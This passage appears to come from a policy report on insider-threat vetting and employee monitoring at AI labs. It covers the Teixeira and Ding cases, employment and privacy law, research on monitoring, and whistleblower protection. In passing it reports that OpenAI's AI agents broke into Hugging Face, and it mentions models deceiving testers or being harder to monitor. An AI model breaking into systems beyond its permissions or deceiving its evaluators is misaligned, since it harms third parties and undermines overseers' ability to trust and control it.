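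The documents eventually spread beyond his Discord group, and news organizations reported on them in early April. The FBI traced the account through Discord's records and arrested him on April 13. Government logs also showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents, but investigators already suspected him and used the logs as confirmation.

Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts of unlawfully keeping and sharing national defense information, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in November 2024. In 2025 he pleaded guilty at a court-martial to obstructing justice and received a dishonorable discharge. The Air Force disciplined 15 people over the case and removed the commander of his wing.

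The Pentagon ordered wider reforms in July 2023. It told its components to recheck who needed access to the most sensitive intelligence, assign officers to track Top Secret material, and plan for systems that detect electronic devices in secure rooms. It also set up an office to oversee insider-threat monitoring. These measures address access and surveillance more than supervisors who choose not to report a problem.

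### Would the SenL scheme have stopped Teixeira?

Teixeira's job would have been SenL-4, like the cluster administrator's, or SenL-5 if he maintained a Weight Enclave. The government had already put him through its most thorough type of investigation, so a higher rating wouldn't have achieved much.

Some SenL-5 rules would have helped. Requiring two people in the room would have ended Teixeira's solitary night shifts, although a colleague at the next desk may not notice what someone is reading. Tools that let a technician repair a system without opening its files would have been more effective, because they would have removed the access he misused.

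In the illustrative monitoring schedule for the middle levels, two unrelated warning signs trigger an inquiry. The September and October memos about Teixeira would probably have triggered one almost six months before his arrest. But he had already been leaking since early that year, and the inquiry would have depended on someone sending the memos to the people running the program.

Fear of overreaction is a good reason to make the first response to a report mild. A supervisor who expects one report to end a young colleague's career may have a quiet word instead. Reporting is easier if the usual result is a conversation and a temporary limit on one kind of access, with no loss of pay. A lab should also let colleagues bypass the manager and report directly to the insider-risk team.

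| | Ding | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2022 to spring 2023, with more uploads that December | About January 2022 to April 2023 |
| Evidence available early | Logs of uploads from May 2022 | A warning from superiors in September 2022 |
| What exposed him | News of his pitch to investors | Press reports and Discord's records |
| Likely level under SenL | 2 to 4, depending on how the lab counts knowledge | 4 or 5 |
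| Main failure | Google accepted his statement before searching its logs | People who knew didn't tell security officials |
| Prison sentence | One year minus a day | 15 years |

### Cases at other technology companies

Ding's sentence was shorter than that of Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car program. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts and received 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Luck from outside the company played a part in that case too. In its 2017 lawsuit against Uber, Google's sister company Waymo said that a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board much like Waymo's.

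More recent court papers mostly contain allegations. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he copied confidential material about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily restricted his work, but such orders preserve the situation while a case proceeds and don't establish that he stole anything. xAI also sued OpenAI, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it didn't adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

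Also in February 2026, federal prosecutors charged three engineers over trade secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies, some of which they allegedly sent to Iran. Prosecutors say that after Google detected one engineer's activity in 2023 and revoked her access, she signed a statement that she hadn't shared confidential information outside the company. If the allegations are true, her statement was false, much as Ding's was, but Google had already cut off her access.

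The xAI and phone-processor cases, like the alleged bugging at OpenAI, concern know-how rather than weights.

### Learning only from people who got caught

Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding advertised his plans on stage, and Teixeira showed his documents to people he couldn't control. A professional spy would avoid both mistakes, so these cases may be a poor guide to the insiders a lab should fear most.

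To see how large this effect could be, suppose 100 careless insiders and 100 careful ones steal from their employers, who catch 80 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones. Then 89 percent of the known cases involve careless people, while 82 percent of the undetected thieves are careful. A lab that designed its monitoring around the known cases would mostly be preparing for careless insiders, whom employers already tend to catch.

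The known cases also make monitoring seem to fail more often than it does. Ding and Teixeira are well known partly because their employers caught them so late. When an analyst stops someone early, the employer may settle the matter privately, leaving no court records. Vetting that turns away a spy leaves even less evidence, because the lab may never learn why the candidate wanted the job.

The fact that both men were exposed from outside is also weak evidence. Even if internal monitoring exposed half of the insiders who get caught, two cases picked at random would both be exposed from outside a quarter of the time. The Defense Department study of convicted employees that RAND cites is similarly limited because it omits insiders who were never caught.

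Warning signs also look clearer in hindsight. Plenty of honest engineers spend months abroad with their families, and technicians are often curious about what their systems are for. A lab can't judge how useful a sign is without knowing how often innocent employees show it, and court records don't include that information.

The two cases show that specific safeguards can fail, but they can't show how many thefts the SenL scheme would prevent. Teixeira's case alone proves that someone can pass the deepest federal background investigation and still leak for more than a year. Ding's case proves that a company can record a theft without noticing it.

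Labs could learn more by recording near misses, such as somebody stopping an upload or an engineer finding she had access she shouldn't. In US aviation, pilots can already report their own mistakes confidentially to a database run by NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. A version for AI labs wouldn't detect spies, who have no reason to report themselves, but it would show how often honest employees accidentally find access that a thief could use.

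## What the law and employees' rights allow

US employers may record and search nearly everything staff do on company computers, so Google could lawfully have searched Linwei Ding's whole upload history on the day it first questioned him. Employers have much less freedom to look into a person's life outside work, which vetting and continuous vetting involve. The SL5 Task Force says it is unresolved whether its monitoring is feasible in states with strict laws, such as California and Illinois. California's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

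### Criminal records, debts and references

When a lab pays an outside company to check a candidate's background, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lab to tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting someone over the report, the lab must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. A candidate whose report includes a stranger's $80,000 debt can then dispute the error, and the company that wrote the report usually has 30 days to investigate.

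California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act generally bars background reports from including convictions more than seven years old, while federal law allows convictions of any age. A custodian's ten-year-old fraud conviction might therefore be missing from a check in San Francisco but appear in one in another state.

ICRAA also complicates continuous vetting. Under the federal act, an employer can get permission once for checks throughout someone's employment, but employment lawyers generally read ICRAA as requiring new notice and permission for each report. Monthly checks on the hypothetical lab's 30 custodians would then take 360 signatures a year. An employee who wins an individual lawsuit over a violation can recover at least $10,000. The lab generally doesn't need permission to check someone it suspects of misconduct, so ICRAA restricts routine screening more than investigations.

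The SenL scheme uses interviews with references at SenL-4 and SenL-5. If an outside company conducts them, a lab must make further disclosures. The lab can avoid most of these disclosures by using its own interviewers, though in California it must still offer the people it checks copies of any public records it finds.

The law on arrests mostly affects SenL-1 and SenL-2, where criminal-record checks make up much of the monitoring. California employers may not look for or use arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, although they may ask about a case that is still awaiting trial. They also can't ask about convictions until they make a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer over a conviction, they must consider how serious it is, how old it is and how it relates to the job, and give the person at least five business days to respond.

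Employers in California may use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. A custodian and a pretraining researcher would both qualify. A payroll clerk would also qualify, because the job involves handling bank details and Social Security numbers, but a product engineer who sees only a released model's output might not.

Any drug questions in the Private SF-86 need editing too, because since 2024 most California employers may not ask applicants about past cannabis use. The state exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, so the lab could probably ask custodians about it under a government partnership.

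### Lie detectors, fingerprints and health

The Energy Department can give a polygraph to people who handle plutonium, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from even suggesting one. The act also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices, which probably include AI software that judges honesty from a person's voice. The ban matters most at SenL-5, where a lab would be most tempted to test people.

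The federal ban on employer polygraph tests has an exception for investigating a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employer must reasonably suspect the person, who must have had access to what went missing, and must explain its reasons in writing. Google might have met these conditions with Ding in December 2023. However, a California employer can only request the test, not require it, and must first tell the person in writing that they may refuse. Federal law also bars firing someone over the result alone. The National Research Council's figures on polygraph errors suggest that the test would be of little use to labs anyway.

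Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) also affects SenL-5 if a lab uses fingerprints or face scans at the entrances to Red Zones in Illinois. The lab must publish a deletion schedule and get a signed release from each person, which it may make a condition of employment. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that every scan could count as a separate violation. If 30 custodians had each scanned in four times a day for 240 days without signing releases, the lab would have faced $28.8 million in damages at the negligent rate. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, which cuts the total to $30,000. For a lab, BIPA is now mostly a paperwork requirement and not a strong reason to avoid biometric locks.

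Medical checks are harder to justify. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't ask about health before making a job offer. After someone starts work, any medical questions or exams must be related to the job and necessary for the business. An alcohol test counts as a medical exam, but a test for illegal drugs doesn't. A lab that copied the Energy Department's yearly psychological interview for its SenL-4 and SenL-5 staff would have to show why jobs such as moving files or fixing servers require it.

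### Staff data and automated decisions

California's privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023. A lab must tell staff what it collects and why, and they can ask to see, correct or delete the data, with exceptions. These rules affect staff at SenL-3 and above most, because the lab would collect far more data about them under the illustrative schedule.

From January 1, 2027, employers must follow new state rules on software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring, suspension and dismissal. They must tell people before using it, explain its output if asked, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a human. The rules mostly don't apply if the decision is made by a person who understands the software's output and has the authority to overrule it. Such a person might also have noticed that someone had stolen the account of Chris, the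 employee in Flynt's simulation.

A lab must also write a risk assessment if it uses software to infer traits such as reliability from systematic observation of its staff. For monitoring already under way, the assessment is due by the end of 2027.

Federal labor law protects most employees who discuss pay and working conditions, even if they have no union, and restricts employer spying on those discussions. INSA's idea of using AI to search messages for signs of disengagement could easily capture such discussions. The legal team that Thiergart and colleagues include in the insider threat program should review that risk before anyone turns the software on.

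California also voids nearly all contracts that bar people from working for a competitor, so the post-employment restrictions at SenL-5 can limit what a former custodian discloses there but not where they work. UK courts enforce such contracts when they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing UK staff on paid leave for up to a year.

### Nationality and citizenship

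Two federal laws restrict a lab's ability to bar foreign staff from SenL-4. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently got green cards, but not against people on temporary work visas. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects all these groups from discrimination by national origin, so a rule against staff born in China would be illegal whatever visa or passport they held.

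Employers may treat people differently when a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export controls are the main example, as in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's foreign employees. But green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum count as US persons under those controls, so employers can't use the controls to justify excluding them. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from noncitizens while checking export compliance.

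Everyone at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, but this takes more effort for someone with parents abroad. In 2025, federal agencies largely stopped pursuing cases about neutral rules with unequal effects. Employees can still sue, so the lab should be able to explain how each question on the form relates to the job.

### How Europe and the UK differ

In Europe, a lab has to justify monitoring before starting it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, an employee's consent usually isn't enough, since few people feel free to refuse their employer. The lab has to show that it needs the data and that a less intrusive method wouldn't work.

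| Practice | US, mainly California | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | After a conditional offer, with limits on age and use | A basic certificate of unspent convictions for most jobs | Only where national law allows it |
| Logs of work computers | Broadly lawful | Need a lawful basis and usually an impact assessment | The same; in Germany, also the agreement of any works council |
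| Fingerprint or face entry | Lawful; Illinois requires a signed release | Only if less intrusive methods won't do | Similar, with national differences |
| Automated dismissal | Notice, explanation and often an appeal, from 2027 | Allowed with safeguards | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

In 2024 the UK's data regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. It found that badges or fobs would have been enough. A lab would have a better case for using these scans at the door to a Weight Enclave, because someone can lend a colleague a badge.

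Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million in 2020 for keeping notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The Private SF-86 would create a somewhat similar file on every recruiter and payroll clerk. A lab can defend deep checks on 30 custodians much more easily than on 3,000 people, so European law favors sorting jobs into tiers.

European human rights law sometimes allows secret monitoring. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether he knew how far the monitoring went. In 2019, however, the court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket whose managers had good reason to suspect serious theft.

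### What the EU and California ask labs to do

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires some of the checks that European privacy law makes difficult. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their most capable models against insiders. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. They must also train staff to recognize and report insider threats.

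Because the code includes people who "might" get access, it covers the cluster engineer, whom a list of authorized users would miss. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy based mainly on the code, also refers to "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights". It applies the security measures only to models at least as capable as some model whose weights anyone can download. The code has no equivalent of the five Sensitivity Levels, and doesn't specify how deep a background check should go or how often a lab should repeat it. A Paris office that can't obtain criminal records might have to rely on identity checks, references and work history.

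Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the insider measures, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models. Companies that haven't signed the code have to show compliance some other way. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules on these models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

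California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. Each developer chooses its own measures, but if it breaks its published framework, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives labs a reason to write cautiously about staff monitoring.

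### Does monitoring change how people behave?

US law lets labs record far more than they need, so labs also have to consider what monitoring does to honest staff. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering about 23,000 workers and found that electronic monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive one with stress (0.11). If half of a group of workers were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 55 percent of the monitored workers had above-median stress, compared with 45 percent of the others.

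Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and got almost the same results for performance and stress. They also found that monitored workers were slightly less satisfied (−0.10) and slightly more likely to break rules or harm their employer (0.09). Many of the underlying studies are surveys, so the link with misconduct may exist partly because companies with more misconduct choose to monitor more.

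Thiel and colleagues addressed that problem with an experiment on 200 US employees, who did tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. Those who believed they were being monitored cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

Other studies show that monitoring can reduce theft and cheating. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to detect specific kinds of theft by waiters. Theft that the software could identify fell by about 22 percent, while revenue rose by about 7 percent. In a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company, Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how often the company appeared to catch callers who claimed false pledges. Some callers cheated more when the apparent risk of being caught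 fell, but a substantial share didn't change their behavior.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the restaurant software looked for particular transactions that a manager could check, whereas much workplace monitoring tracks general effort. If that difference explains the results, it is another reason to prefer specific triggers. None of these studies included spies, who expect monitoring and plan around it, so the 22 percent figure can't be applied to the theft of weights.

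Temporary monitoring may reduce compliance after it ends. Staats and colleagues (2017) studied electronic monitoring of handwashing in 71 hospital units. Compliance rose at first and later declined, and in units that stopped the monitoring it fell below its starting level. A lab that monitors an engineer closely for two months and then stops might see something similar, although deleting logs isn't much like failing to wash your hands.

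Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes toward monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive, but that stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. This only partly supports the common defense that the harm comes from monitoring secretly or too broadly. A lab should still tell its staff what it records and who reads it, because doing so takes little effort and probably preserves some goodwill. But it shouldn't expect openness to remove the stress, which would be highest among custodians.

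### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

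OpenAI said an investigation found that the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. The company gave no specifics and didn't link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

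In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. According to the letter, policies for the investigation were still being developed during it. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models monitorable, and board members and executives knew about this work. Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

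In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write that she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

If that is accurate, Wang did what a lab should want from the cluster engineer who still has administrator rights after an outage. Firing someone for it would teach colleagues to keep quiet about such mistakes. But OpenAI may know of other conduct that the letter leaves out. IT's records should at least show whether and when she asked.

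Both sides could be partly right in the other two cases, because a company can have a clear written rule about sharing information while its managers routinely let people bend it during an emergency. Neither account explains how the investigation began, so the case isn't evidence that monitoring exposed anyone.

### Protecting people who report danger

The people a lab monitors most closely are often the ones who would notice a danger first. An interpretability researcher at SenL-4 may see signs that a model is deceiving its testers, and a custodian knows when someone skips a security step. Either might save copies of the evidence before reporting it. Detection software can flag this as the start of a theft, because it involves unusual files, a large download and perhaps contact with someone outside the company.

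SB 53 protects some of these people, called covered employees, from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. If retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports each quarter with directors, except any director accused in the report.

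SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A dangerous-capability tester clearly qualifies, but a cluster administrator's status is less certain. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the person's own managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. The three OpenAI researchers probably held jobs that qualify, but they don't claim in their letter that OpenAI broke SB 53, and the law wouldn't protect sharing information with METR.

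The threshold for danger is also high. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits SB 53 with recognizing that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

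Two other laws fill some of the gaps, though neither helps much when a danger breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or a manager. It could help the cluster administrator if the lab's published framework misrepresented its security, since SB 53 makes that illegal. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or government official to report a suspected violation.

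A Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Senators also proposed a version that covers contractors as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither had passed when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. EU whistleblower protection, which extends to contractors, has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

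Fear of losing money can also keep people from speaking out. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Labs could rule out such terms in the agreements staff sign at each level.

None of these laws determines who may read the logs. An anonymous reporting channel gives people little protection if the lab records who opened the reporting page. Anonymity is weakest at the top sensitivity level, where only a few people could have written a report about an unsafe transfer of weights. A lab could have an outside company host the channel and bar insider-risk analysts from trying to identify who wrote a report. If an analyst has a separate reason to investigate someone who has reported a danger, the lab could require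 a lawyer outside the security team to approve the search first.

Detailed logs also make retaliation easier to disguise. An analyst who reads a custodian's record every week will eventually find a broken rule, which the lab can then cite as the reason for a dismissal. One protection is to check how the lab treated others who broke the same rule, which requires records of past penalties. The lab should also give its reasons in writing, as the Energy Department's program does. By Korbak's account, OpenAI did not do this.
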